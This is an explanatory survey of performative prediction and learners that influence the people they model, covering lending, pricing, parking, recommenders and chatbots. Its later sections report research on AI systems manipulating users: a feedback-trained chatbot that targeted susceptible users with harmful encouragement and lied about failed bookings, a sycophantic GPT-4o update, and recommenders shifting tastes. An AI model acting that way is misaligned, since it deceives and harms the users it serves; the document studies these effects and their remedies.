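Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, works out how long a lender should keep approving a type whose repayment rate it doesn't know. Let p̂ be the lender's current estimate after n observations, c the break-even rate and γ the discount factor. The value of lending once more and then acting optimally is

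p̂ − c + γ × (expected value of the situation after the next outcome).

The lender should approve if this is positive. Otherwise it should stop lending permanently, since no new records will arrive to change its estimate. An approval can be worthwhile even if p̂ is below c, because the information it provides may lead to profitable loans later. This information is worth most when the lender has few records, so the required repayment rate starts low and rises towards c as records accumulate.

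In the five-loan example, suppose the lender initially considers every repayment rate equally likely. At γ = 0.99, it should keep lending after two repayments out of five, whereas the simple rule would have stopped. Even the best policy mistakenly rejects some types. It stops lending for good if the first two loans default, which happens to 9% of types that repay 70% of the time. Wei proves that a lender that doesn't discount the future should never stop completely.

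*Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) shows that with finitely many types, the best policy can be calculated separately for each. This puts rare types at a disadvantage. Suppose γ is 0.999 per applicant. The discount factor from one applicant of a given type to the next is then 0.998 if the type makes up half of all applicants, but only 0.91 if it makes up 1%, because the lender waits much longer between applicants of the rare type. If two out of five loans to each type have been repaid, the lender should keep lending to the common type and stop lending to the rare one. Both could be equally creditworthy, but the lender has less to gain from finding out about the rare type.

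### Applicants who adapt as well

A lender sees outcomes only for the applicants it approves, and if applicants also game the approval rule, it can't fully trust their features. In *Strategic Apple Tasting* (Harris, Podimata and Wu, 2023), each applicant can shift their features by up to a distance δ to get approved, but the lender's profit from a loan depends on the original features.

The first method raises the cutoff by exactly what an applicant could gain by gaming. Applicants who fall short of the original cutoff can't reach the new one even by gaming, and those between the two cutoffs exaggerate only enough to land exactly on the new one. Anyone strictly above the new cutoff has therefore reported truthfully, and the lender learns only from these applicants' records. It doesn't need to explore deliberately if applicants are diverse enough and profit is a linear function of their features,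 because it can then learn from approved applicants the weights that apply to everyone. In the earlier example, each type had its own unrelated repayment rate, so data on one type didn't help the lender predict another's.

The second method approves everyone for a while, which removes any reason to cheat, and then fixes a rule. A third method handles applicants who arrive in the worst possible order by choosing at random among a very large set of candidate rules. The table gives regret relative to a lender that knew everyone's true features and used the best fixed rule. The number of features is d, feature vectors lie on a sphere of radius 1, and the bounds leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

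| Applicants | Method | Regret over T applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Random and diverse | Raise the cutoff, use clean records only | d^(5/2) √T / (1 − δ)^(d/2) |
| Random and diverse | Approve everyone first, then fix a rule | d T^(2/3) |
| Worst-case order | Choose at random among many rules | T^((d+1)/(d+2)) |

The first bound grows most slowly with T, but with ten features and δ = 0.1, it falls below the second only after more than 20 billion applicants. Clean records become rare when many applicants can cheat, and Harris and colleagues leave open whether a lender could also learn from the other records.

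### Who bears the cost of exploration

A lender that wants fewer mistaken rejections needs longer trials. The table again uses a break-even rate of 60%.

| Trial loans | Chance of rejecting a type that repays 70% | Expected defaults if the type repays 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16% | 2.5 |
| 20 | 11% | 10 |
| 50 | 5% | 25 |
| 100 | 1% | 50 |

The lender can spread its losses over all its loans, but each borrower who defaults is left with a damaged credit record. Any benefit goes mainly to later applicants of the same type. The burden is also heavier for a small group, because a trial of 50 loans involves half the members of a group of 100 but only 0.5% of a group of 10,000.

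Kilbertus and colleagues reject complete randomisation, which in the courts would mean releasing defendants by a coin flip. They also consider it wasteful to refuse loans at random to people who will probably repay. Such refusals do not help learning, because a rejected applicant produces no repayment record. Their *semi-logistic* policy therefore approves everyone with a favourable prediction and randomises only among the rest, giving those with worse predictions a lower chance of approval.

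Extra approvals cause different harms in different fields. A defendant gains from an exploratory release, but someone else may become the victim of a crime. An exploratory medical test can harm a patient who was unlikely to need it, and exploratory patrols expose more residents to police stops.

Disagreement between decision-makers can provide some of the same information without a deliberate experiment. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) notes that a person whose outcome stays hidden under one decision-maker might have had it recorded under another. The paper uses the assignment of cases to decision-makers to work out what the data can establish about a model's errors. This evidence would disappear if every judge or loan officer followed the same model, because the same kinds of people would go unobserved everywhere.

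## How can a learner find what is best once its own influence counts?

A lender that approves some applicants it is unsure about learns whether they repay under its current rule. To find the best rule, it must also know how applicants would behave under rules it has never used. Most learning algorithms don't look for this information, however much they explore.

### Where value-based learners end up

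A *value-based* learner estimates how much reward each action will bring in each state, and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study what such learners end up doing when rewards depend on the policy as well as on the action. In one of their examples, other drivers cut off a driverless car because they know it always gives way. This has reportedly happened on real roads.

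Suppose the car insists on its right of way with probability p, while other drivers expect it to do so with probability q. Bell and colleagues liken the car to *Newcomb's problem*, a puzzle from decision theory in which a predictor rewards people who would turn down an easy gain. With the payoffs they use for the puzzle, insisting earns 10q on average and yielding earns 5 + 10q. The car's average reward is

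p × 10q + (1 − p)(5 + 10q) = 5 + 10q − 5p.

Whatever other drivers expect, yielding earns 5 more than insisting. But their expectations follow the car's policy, so q equals p and the reward is 5 + 5p. Always insisting therefore earns 10, and always yielding earns 5. A value-based learner that keeps exploring finds yielding better every time it compares the two actions, so if it settles on a policy, it settles on always yielding.

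Bell and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose the learner's policy converges, its estimates become accurate for that policy, and it eventually takes only the actions with the highest estimates. Then the policy must be *ratifiable*, which means that every action it takes is the best one available given that the learner follows this policy. Otherwise the learner would eventually estimate that another action is better and change its policy. In the states a policy visits, ratifiability is the same condition as performative stability, so these learners have the same limitation as repeated retraining. A learner that stops exploring may do better by luck. For example, it could keep insisting because it never finds out that yielding brings a higher reward.

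A ratifiable policy exists whenever the environment responds continuously, but learners don't always reach one. In *Death in Damascus*, another puzzle in the paper, a traveller chooses between two cities and earns 10 for avoiding Death, who picks each city as often as the traveller's policy does. Choosing each city half the time is both ratifiable and optimal, and earns 5 on average. A learner that picks its current favourite 99% of the time can't follow this policy, so it earns only about 0.2 on average and can't settle on either city. Softmax learners did converge in a similar game if they reduced their randomness slowly enough, but the paper constructs a three-action environment in which they never converge.

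Bell and colleagues suggest learning the value of whole policies instead of single actions, but are unsure how practical this is. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from their theorem.

### The part of the gradient that retraining ignores

Let L(θ, m) be the average loss of model θ on data whose distribution depends on a number m, such as average demand. If deploying θ moves m, the slope of the total loss has two terms:

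total slope = ∂L/∂θ + (dm/dθ) × ∂L/∂m.

The first term measures how changing the model would improve its fit to the present data. The second measures how the loss would change because the data move. Retraining uses only the first term and stops at a stable model, where that term is zero. At an optimal model inside the permitted range, the two terms add up to zero.

For the car, which maximises reward, the first term is −5 and the second is +10. The total slope is +5, so retraining moves in the wrong direction.

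A learner that knows both terms can still miss the best model if the total loss has several low points. Ray and colleagues use a result from Miller and colleagues' *Outside the Echo Chamber* that rules out several low points if εβ/μ is below ½ and the data shift in a suitably regular way. This threshold is half the limit for retraining, and it is also the value at which the stable model in Miller and colleagues' example changes from the best available to the worst.

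### Measuring a response that takes time

The second term is harder to estimate when people respond slowly. Suppose a seller charges a price θ and weekly demand eventually settles at 10 − θ. For revenue, the first term is current demand and the second is −θ. A seller that ignores the second term keeps raising its price until nobody buys. The best price is 5, which brings in 25 a week.

Now suppose only a tenth of customers respond to a new price each week. A seller that changes its price weekly and measures the effect after one week sees only a tenth of the eventual fall in demand. If it treats the response so far as the whole response, it settles on too high a price:

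| Weeks each price is held | Share of customers who have responded | Price the seller settles on | Weekly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9.09 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 41% | 7.09 | 20.6 |
| 10 | 65% | 6.06 | 23.9 |
| 22 | 90% | 5.26 | 24.9 |

Ray and colleagues therefore hold each decision for several rounds, and the wait grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy they want. One version of their method uses knowledge of how the settled data depend on the decision to calculate both terms. The other uses only the loss: it shifts the decision in a random direction, waits, and then steps away from that direction by an amount proportional to the loss. These steps follow the total slope on average, but each one is very noisy. To reach a squared distance τ from the optimum with d decision variables, the first version needs about 1/τ rounds and the second about d²/τ², ignoring constants and logarithms.

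In the parking simulation, the loss is the squared gap between a block's occupancy and the 70% target, plus a tiny penalty on price changes. With occupancy held fixed, changing the price affects only the penalty, so retraining would return to the starting price. Nearly all the useful information is in the second term, which captures how price affects occupancy.

On the 600 block of Beach Street, the city raised the hourly price from $3 to $4.25 during its pilot, and average midday occupancy fell from about 61% to 41%. The paper fits a straight line through these two points, which puts the best price at about $2.40. Both versions of the method approached the best price in simulation. But the simulation treats the fitted line as the true effect of price on occupancy, which assumes that nothing else that changed during the pilot affected occupancy.

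On one block of Hawthorne Street, the estimated effect has the opposite sign, with occupancy rising 45 percentage points for each extra dollar. The method therefore recommends lowering the price on a block that was already about 90% full. A rise in demand for other reasons seems a more likely explanation than drivers preferring higher prices.

The waiting times are also doubtful. The paper estimates that about 4% of drivers on the Beach Street block respond each week, so only 28% would have responded after the eight weeks for which the city typically held a price. But that estimate assumes that occupancy had fully settled by the end of each price period. Eight weeks probably works in the simulation because the first term is almost zero, so the best price depends on whether the measured response has the right sign but barely on its strength.

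### Extrapolating instead of waiting

Izzo and colleagues' method avoids the wait by extrapolating from recent rounds. For the seller, a price rise of 1 lowers the next week's demand by 0.1, and 0.9 of any change carries over from each week to the next. The long-run effect is therefore −0.1/(1 − 0.9) = −1, which gives the correct price of 5. But when memory is long, a small error in the estimated carry-over can change the price substantially. If the seller estimated the carry-over at 0.95, its estimate of the long-run effect would double to −2, and it would settle on a price of 3.33.

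The method builds on *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (2021), which estimates the two terms separately for a population that responds immediately. Izzo and colleagues add the population's previous state. They compare models and data across past deployments to estimate both the immediate response and the carry-over. This requires at least twice as many past deployments as the model has parameters, if the same number of parameters describes the data. That would be impractical for a large model, but people rarely react to individual weights. If applicants react only to their credit score, the learner can estimate their response to the score and then calculate how each weight affects the score.

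In one simulation, a population took 64 rounds to lose 99% of its earlier state. The method came close to the optimum within 50 deployments, before the population could have settled once. In another, spammers gradually rewrote their messages to get past a filter. The method found the optimal filter in six deployments, while retraining converged to a filter with about 10% higher loss.

The theorem is much less encouraging than these simulations. It guarantees only that the method gets close to a point where the total slope is zero. The bound on the squared slope falls as T^(−1/5) over T deployments, so halving it takes 32 times as many deployments. Errors in estimating the data also keep the bound above zero, however large T is.

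### Trying out policies

For policies, the second term includes changes in rewards and in every transition probability. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, avoid estimating these separately. Their *zeroth-order Frank–Wolfe* method, so called because it measures rewards but never slopes, repeats four steps:

1. Pick a random direction in which to shift the policy's action probabilities, keeping the total in each state at 1.
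2. Deploy the policy with a small shift in that direction and measure its total reward in the environment it produces. Do the same with the opposite shift.
3. Multiply the difference in reward by the direction, rescale it, and average over many directions to estimate the total slope.
4. In each state, find the action with the highest estimated slope and move a fixed fraction of the way towards nearly always taking it.

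In the driverless-car example, a policy of insisting 40% of the time earns 7, and a policy of insisting 60% of the time earns 8. Dividing the difference of 1 by the 0.2 change in probability gives the correct slope of +5. Comparing the two actions under either policy would give −5.

To prove that the method finds the optimum, Chen and Huang add an *entropy bonus* of −λ ln π(a|s) to each reward, which favours unpredictable policies. They assume that the environment responds smoothly and that every state receives at least some fixed share of visits under any policy. They also require the bonus to outweigh the environment's sensitivity. The bonus curves the objective downward, like a dome, while the environment's response may curve it upward. If the bonus outweighs that response, any policy with zero total slope is optimal. Increasing λ isn't always enough, because the bonus a policy collects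 also depends on transitions, and if these respond too strongly, no λ meets the condition.

Chen and Huang tested the method with five states, four actions, γ = 0.95 and λ = 0.5. The reward for an action equals the probability with which the policy takes it, so more consistent policies get higher rewards. Both methods started from a policy that takes every action equally often. Retraining never changed this policy, because all actions looked equally good. The new method reached a higher total reward, with or without the bonus.

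This experiment falls outside the theorem, though. The theorem's conditions rule out any policy that has zero total slope but is not optimal. The starting policy is not optimal, yet its total slope is also zero, by symmetry. The method probably escapes because its steps have a fixed size, even when the estimated slopes are little more than noise. A method whose steps shrink with the slope could have stayed there much longer.

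Basu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, extend a standard tool called the policy gradient theorem, which expresses the slope of total reward as an average over the policy's own journeys. When the environment also depends on the policy, the chain rule gives three contributions from each step of a journey, discounted by γ to the power t:

- the value of the action taken × the slope of ln π(a|s)
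- γ × the value of the next state × the slope of ln P_π(s′|s, a)
- the slope of r_π(s, a).

Ordinary policy gradient methods use only the first. The other two require an estimate of how the environment responds to the policy, which trajectories don't provide unless the learner also varies the policy. *Performative Policy Gradient* analyses softmax policies with and without an entropy bonus. Mandal notes that guarantees of reaching the optimum need conditions such as a dominant regulariser or a softmax policy.

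### What the search costs

The simulations differ too much for a direct contest, but they give a sense of what each method requires.

| Method | What the learner uses | Trials | Waiting | What people face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray and colleagues, response known | How settled data depend on the decision | 15 prices | 8 weeks each | Gradual price changes |
| Ray and colleagues, loss only | The loss after each trial | 120 prices | 1 week each | Randomly shifted prices |
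| Izzo and colleagues, spam | A known type of distribution | 6 models | None | Models with small random changes |
| Chen and Huang | Total reward of each trial policy | About 802,000 policies | Until the environment has responded | Slightly shifted policies |

Both parking schedules last 120 weeks. The version that used a known response did better with fewer, longer trials, while the one that used only the loss needed frequent price changes to average out its random shifts.

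Chen and Huang's figure comes from 401 updates, each using 1,000 pairs of trial policies. If each policy were tried for one day, the trials would take almost 2,200 years. The number of trials in their theorem grows roughly as the inverse fourth power of the permitted error, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many trials. Running this many is feasible in a simulator that includes people's responses, but then the result depends on how well the simulator predicts those responses.

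Smaller shifts expose people to less experimentation but make the effect harder to measure. A shift a tenth as large needs about a hundred times as many observations for the same precision. In the spam simulation, a method that used only the loss eventually identified the best filter, but the randomly shifted filters it deployed along the way performed worse than its best estimate. Waiting also leaves people under an inferior model until the next update.

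Basu and colleagues' approach could require fewer trials if the learner already has a good model of how the environment responds. Otherwise, the learner must deploy different policies to learn one. Izzo and colleagues' method needs the fewest trials in these simulations, but it relies most on assumptions about the form of the data.

### Is the regularised optimum the one wanted?

An entropy bonus changes which policy is best. In Chen and Huang's experiment, always taking the same action earns a total reward of 20, while choosing at random earns 5. With λ = 0.5, the policy that maximizes reward plus the bonus takes one action about 92% of the time in each state and earns 17.1 in actual reward. In general, the bonus reduces actual reward by at most λ ln A/(1 − γ), where A is the number of actions, and this limit is 13.9 in the experiment.

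Once λ exceeds about 0.61, choosing at random is the best policy in this environment, so retraining was at the optimum all along. The theorem requires λ to exceed 20,000, even if transitions were fixed and visits were spread evenly. In this environment, the method is therefore guaranteed to work only when the bonus is so large that choosing at random is best.

Some randomness can be useful in itself, as in Death in Damascus or in the one-state example where the best policy takes action a with probability 1/4. But the bonus, like the penalty in that example, favours the right amount of randomness only by coincidence.

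Even without the bonus, the learner would still have its own objective, and Izzo and colleagues point out that the optimal model may lead people to behave in ways that make them easy to classify but don't benefit them. They cite *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, which found cases where optimising in this way maximises a measure of the harm to the people being classified. The change in behaviour can also benefit both sides, as when cheaper parking fills half-empty streets. Izzo and colleagues therefore recommend studying the population that the optimal model produces, whether or not producing it counts as steering.

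## Do learners that anticipate their influence begin to steer?

Steering means choosing an action because of the future state it brings about. A learner that judges each model by the population it produces has an incentive to choose one that makes the population easier to predict. A learner can also change people without steering. The seller that ignored how demand responds drove all its customers away, but it did not choose its prices to make them leave.

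We can test whether a learner is steering by letting the population develop as it would have under some default action, whatever the learner does. If the learner's choice changes, it was steering, because its choice depended on its influence over the population's future state. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses a formal version of this idea called an *instrumental control incentive*. In a diagram with an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly affects, this incentive can exist only if arrows lead from the action to the population's state and from there to the reward.

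By this test, repeated retraining doesn't steer, because it already treats the data as fixed. A learner that seeks the performative optimum usually does steer. For example, the seller that settles on the best price of 5 would charge more if demand couldn't fall, so it holds its price down to keep customers.

Learners can come to steer a population without being instructed to, in at least three ways. A learner may plan far enough ahead to benefit from changing the population. An outer process may compare learners and keep those whose side effects happened to improve their performance. Or a learner may have an explicit model of how people respond and use it to optimise its actions.

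### Planning far enough ahead for influence to pay

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine a recommender that can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. Bob dislikes the first conspiracy video, which earns the recommender −100. It changes his views, and each later one earns 100. If doing nothing earns 0, a recommender that plans two steps ahead only breaks even by influencing Bob, but one that plans three steps ahead gains 100. With an endless horizon and a discount factor γ, influence pays if

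−100 + 100(γ + γ² + γ³ + …) > 0,

which is true whenever γ is above ½. The paper proves a more general result for irreversible changes between two sets of preferences. If the changed person yields a higher average reward than the unchanged one ever could, a long enough horizon makes influence optimal.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) showed the effect in an earlier simulation with trained recommenders. They represented tastes as directions on a circle, with users' tastes starting near 130°. Users whose tastes moved towards 80° or 270° chose less randomly, which made them more rewarding to serve. The table gives scores for the content users chose, judged by their tastes at the time, by their starting tastes and by the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations.

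| Recommender trained for | Tastes at the time | Starting tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Total engagement over time | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Total engagement, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender gathered users in one small region of the circle, where they engaged more with content they would not have valued before. The short-sighted recommender pushed them the same way, but less strongly. The researchers chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would exploit the opportunity to raise engagement by moving users, so the experiment doesn't show how often that opportunity exists in real services.

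The same study also illustrates the third route. A neural network learned from 7,500 simulated histories how users' tastes shift, and a new recommender then trained on the network instead of the users. This recommender shifted tastes just as harmfully. The network's estimates put the recommender's total over the three measures at 7.17, but the true total was 3.36. For the penalised version, the estimate was close (15.15 against a true total of 15.52). The estimates ranked the two policies correctly but greatly understated the harm of the worse one, perhaps because training against a model rewards policies that exploit the model's errors.

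### When selection reveals a hidden incentive

A learner can steer even if its own updates ignore the future. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive *hidden* if the learner behaves as though it weren't there. They built two small tests to find out when a learner starts to act on such an incentive.

In the first, a learner predicts two numbers that both average zero. If it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other loses all its variance in the next round. The false prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but makes the next round easier. In the second, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

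| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperate | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by ½ and raises the next one by 1, so it increases the total discounted reward only if γ is above ½. The agents had γ = 0, so they should always have defected, and with ordinary training they almost always did.

Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often learned to cooperate. Each agent's own updates still favoured defecting, but the selection step favoured steady cooperators because they earn 0 per round, while steady defectors earn −½. The first test gave similar results. A company that compares models by their results after users have adapted could create the same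 kind of selection.

Learning can also reveal the incentive without selection. A value-based learner with γ = 0 and no outer loop mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, though only from a starting point designed to allow it. The learner averages its rewards for each action without knowing its previous move. During long stretches of cooperation, most of the rewards it records for cooperating are 0, and during stretches of defection, most of those it records for defecting are −½. Cooperation can therefore look as good as defection, even though it always gives a lower current reward.

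The proposed remedy, environment swapping, rotates learners through separate copies of the environment, so when one cooperates, another receives the benefit. This returned the results of both tests almost to normal, though cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and selection after every round.

In a more realistic simulation of news recommendation, users grow more interested in topics they see and more loyal if they like the top article. Selection for accuracy made users' interests change faster and further. Among recommenders with accuracy above 60%, it caused more change even when accuracy was the same. Swapping did little to prevent these effects. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the copies became so different that good recommendations in one were no longer good in another.

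### Chatbots that learn from approval

User ratings such as a thumbs-up are cheap to collect, but training on them rewards whatever earns approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues' *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained language model, on its latest ratings from users played by other language models. Within a few rounds of training, the model encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, agreed with extreme political opinions and lied that failed bookings had succeeded.

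In conversations resembling therapy, the researchers let only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these susceptible users from their descriptions and gave harmful encouragement only to them, behaving properly with everyone else. Suppose such encouragement gains reward g from a susceptible user and loses l with any other. A chatbot that can't tell users apart gains on average only if 0.02g exceeds 0.98l, so g must be more than 49 times l, whereas one that can tell them apart gains from any positive g. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity detected no change in the model trained with 2% susceptible users.

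Only some of this behaviour is steering. In the therapy conversations, which lasted for one reply, the chatbot won approval by endorsing wishes that users already had. In another task, its reward depended on what users did next. They were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who tried it had a good experience and rated the chatbot's later replies more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this user feedback was unrealistic.

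Attempts to correct the behaviour had mixed results. Safety data hardly helped in the therapy task, even when it made up 75% of the training examples. Removing conversations that a second model judged harmful stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it then used the subtler tactic of talking users out of wanting to book, for instance by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather.

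There is one well-documented case with real users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter people, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its combined changes probably weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users in a small trial liked it.

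OpenAI's account shows that the training signal and the choice of which model to release can both favour flattery. It doesn't show that the model changed users in order to win later approval, since flattery can earn a thumbs-up immediately.

### How much covert influence adds up

Steering people is worthwhile only if they can be influenced. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether they can be with 3,160 registered voters in three US states. Participants first used a custom-built chatbot for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot in one group argued against each participant's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

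The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36. On a question about a payment of $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points. The covert effect did not clearly grow across weekly surveys.

Lack of opportunity explains much of the difference. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had been in a conversation that mentioned basic income. The share rose to 60% after the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to the platform. If the whole effect came from people who had been in such a conversation, it averaged about 0.06 standard deviations among them, still far below the effect of the open conversation. Persuasive ability was not the main obstacle, since *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive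 in conversation than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations.

A smaller test by Velez and colleagues suggests how influence might accumulate. They paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that quietly favoured it. Opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. If influence fades at a constant rate, about 84% of it carries over from one week to the next. A steady weekly push would then add up to at most 1/(1 − 0.84), or roughly six times one week's effect. This estimate is rough and comes from a different topic, but it suggests that there is a limit to how far slow persuasion can move opinions.

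These results are evidence against the fear that an assistant could quietly transform its users' politics within weeks, but they are weaker evidence about learners that discover how to steer. This chatbot followed a fixed instruction to be discreet, whereas a trained one could find out which users respond best and on which topics. The average effect of 0.034 standard deviations would also result if 2% of people moved by 1.7 standard deviations and nobody else moved, though the study gives no sign of this. And a platform can detect effects that hardly matter to any one person. With a million users in each of two groups, the standard error would be about 0.0014, so a selection process could still favour a model for an effect of 0.034.

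### Steering another learner

The population can steer too. Some ride-hailing drivers have gone offline together to trigger surge pricing, then returned to collect the higher fares. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue that whoever updates more slowly leads. Suppose an email provider retrains its spam filter every few hours and spammers change their messages once a week. Each new batch of messages then shapes the filter it will face, so the spammers do best by choosing messages with that retrained filter in mind. If the filter stays in place for months, the provider leads and the spammers adapt to it.

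The paper proves that learning converges to the equilibrium in which the slower side leads, provided the difference in speed is large enough and the population learns with low regret. A learner that retrains rapidly can therefore be steered by the population. But in logistic regression where people can change their features and not their true outcomes, both sides do better when the population leads.

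Choosing an action partly for its effect on another learner's next update is called *opponent shaping*. The two ride-hailing platforms from the earlier pricing example show how it works. At c = 0.4, each raises its price by 0.625 in the Nash equilibrium. Now suppose one platform changes its price once a year and the other adjusts every day. The slower platform's slope has two terms:

total slope = (effect of its own price on its payoff) + (rival's response) × (effect of the rival's price on its payoff).

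At the Nash price, the first term is zero. The rival raises its price by 0.2 for each unit that the slower platform adds, and each unit of the rival's increase is worth 0.25 to the slower platform. The total slope is therefore 0.05, so the slower platform raises its price. It settles at 0.65 and the rival at 0.63. The slower platform earns only 0.2% more than before, while its rival earns 1.7% more. If both platforms allow for the other's response in this way, both charge 0.66 and earn 1.9% more. Steering a rival can help both competitors at their customers' expense, even if they never agree on a price.

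### Do shorter horizons help?

A recommender that plans only one step ahead has no incentive to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. But some kinds of influence increase reward immediately. Clickbait raises clicks at first but later makes users distrust the service, and only a learner with a longer horizon takes that later effect into account. The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues notes that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes a similar diagnosis from OpenAI, that the flattering update had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

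A short horizon therefore removes some incentives, but it also keeps the learner from accounting for the downsides of acting on others. It also fails as a safeguard if an outer process selects for long-run results, as in the prisoner's dilemma test with γ = 0. There is still little evidence about long horizons in chatbots. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps, but they attribute this to unstable training.

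### Leaving one path out of the reward

Farquhar and colleagues remove the incentive directly. They divide the environment into ordinary states and *delicate* ones, such as political beliefs, where it is hard to say what a good outcome would be and easy to do deliberate harm. A *path-specific objective* then scores an action by the reward it would bring if the delicate state had developed as it would under a default action:

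- ordinary objective: reward(action, delicate state that results from the action)
- path-specific objective: reward(action, delicate state that results from the default).

In the simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and an ordinary learner pushes that person into the river. If the reward is instead calculated as if the agent couldn't move the person, the short way earns nothing even after a push, so the agent goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way, because the objective removes only the incentive to move the person.

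The researchers also applied the method to Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, with users' interests as the delicate state. Over 100 runs, it reduced the drift in interests without noticeably lowering accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. But interests still drifted, as they did under random recommendations, because users in this simulation always grow more interested in what they see. If the articles that best match a user's present views also radicalise that user, a recommender can cause harm with no incentive to do so.

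Applying the method to real people is harder. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't establish what would have happened if an action had affected the reward through some paths and not others, so the designer has to rely on a simulator or further assumptions. The choice of delicate states also matters. In the clickbait example, treating users' trust as delicate would remove the recommender's incentive to protect it, and clickbait would seem the better choice at every step. In the news simulation, Farquhar and colleagues left loyalty outside the delicate state, so a recommender could still benefit from earning it.

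### Penalties and the missing neutral baseline

A penalty goes further than a path-specific objective because it discourages change instead of just not rewarding it. In the recommender simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the penalty greatly reduced the shift in tastes but also cut engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. The favourable scores in the other two columns are partly circular, since the penalised recommender was trained on those same measures.

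Penalties can also discourage changes that people would welcome. A reader persuaded by good evidence has departed from the baseline just as much as one misled by the service. The simulation allows for some natural change by using random recommendations as one baseline, but a random feed also influences people. Here it moved tastes in the opposite direction from the trained recommenders.

The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues argues that this problem has no purely technical solution. When preferences change, someone has to decide which version of the person should judge the result. The paper compares eight objectives and finds flaws in all of them. Five show the difficulty:

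| Who judges the outcome | Why it seems reasonable | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | They are the one living through it | It pays to make them easier to satisfy |
| The person at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Successful manipulation earns approval |
| The person at the start | Changing their mind earns no credit | The system can lock in their first views |
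| The person as they would have become without the system | It allows natural change | It gives up on helping them improve on that |
| Every version they could become | Any influence must suit all of them | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

Bob's example shows several of these flaws. If he already believes in conspiracies when the system arrives, serving his starting preferences means keeping him that way. If the system must leave every version of Bob at least as well off as if it had done nothing, it can't show him conspiracy videos, but it also can't do much else. Serving someone's starting preferences can also mean changing them. The paper describes Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An assistant that serves his original ambition makes him a poet, which turns him against being one.

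### When steering is the purpose

People deploy some systems in order to change outcomes. Krueger and colleagues mention collision alerts, which work by making their own predictions false. Tutors and therapy chatbots are supposed to change people, and San Francisco's parking prices are meant to move drivers to emptier streets. These systems would be useless if their objectives didn't count effects that pass through the future state.

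Suppose 100 drivers choose between a main road, which takes 10 minutes plus a quarter of a minute for each driver on it, and a side road that always takes 30 minutes. A navigation app that ignores its own effect on traffic sends everyone to whichever road is currently faster, so they all spend 35 minutes on the main road one day and 30 on the side road the next. If drivers instead chose for themselves until neither road was faster, 80 would take the main road and everyone's trip would take 30 minutes.

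An app that steers traffic would send only 40 drivers down the main road. They would take 20 minutes, the other 60 would take 30 on the side road, and the average would fall to 26. The app has to send those 60 the slower way because their absence speeds up the main road. If drivers take turns, each saves four minutes on average, but if the app always sends the same 60 down the side road, they save nothing and the other 40 save ten minutes every day.
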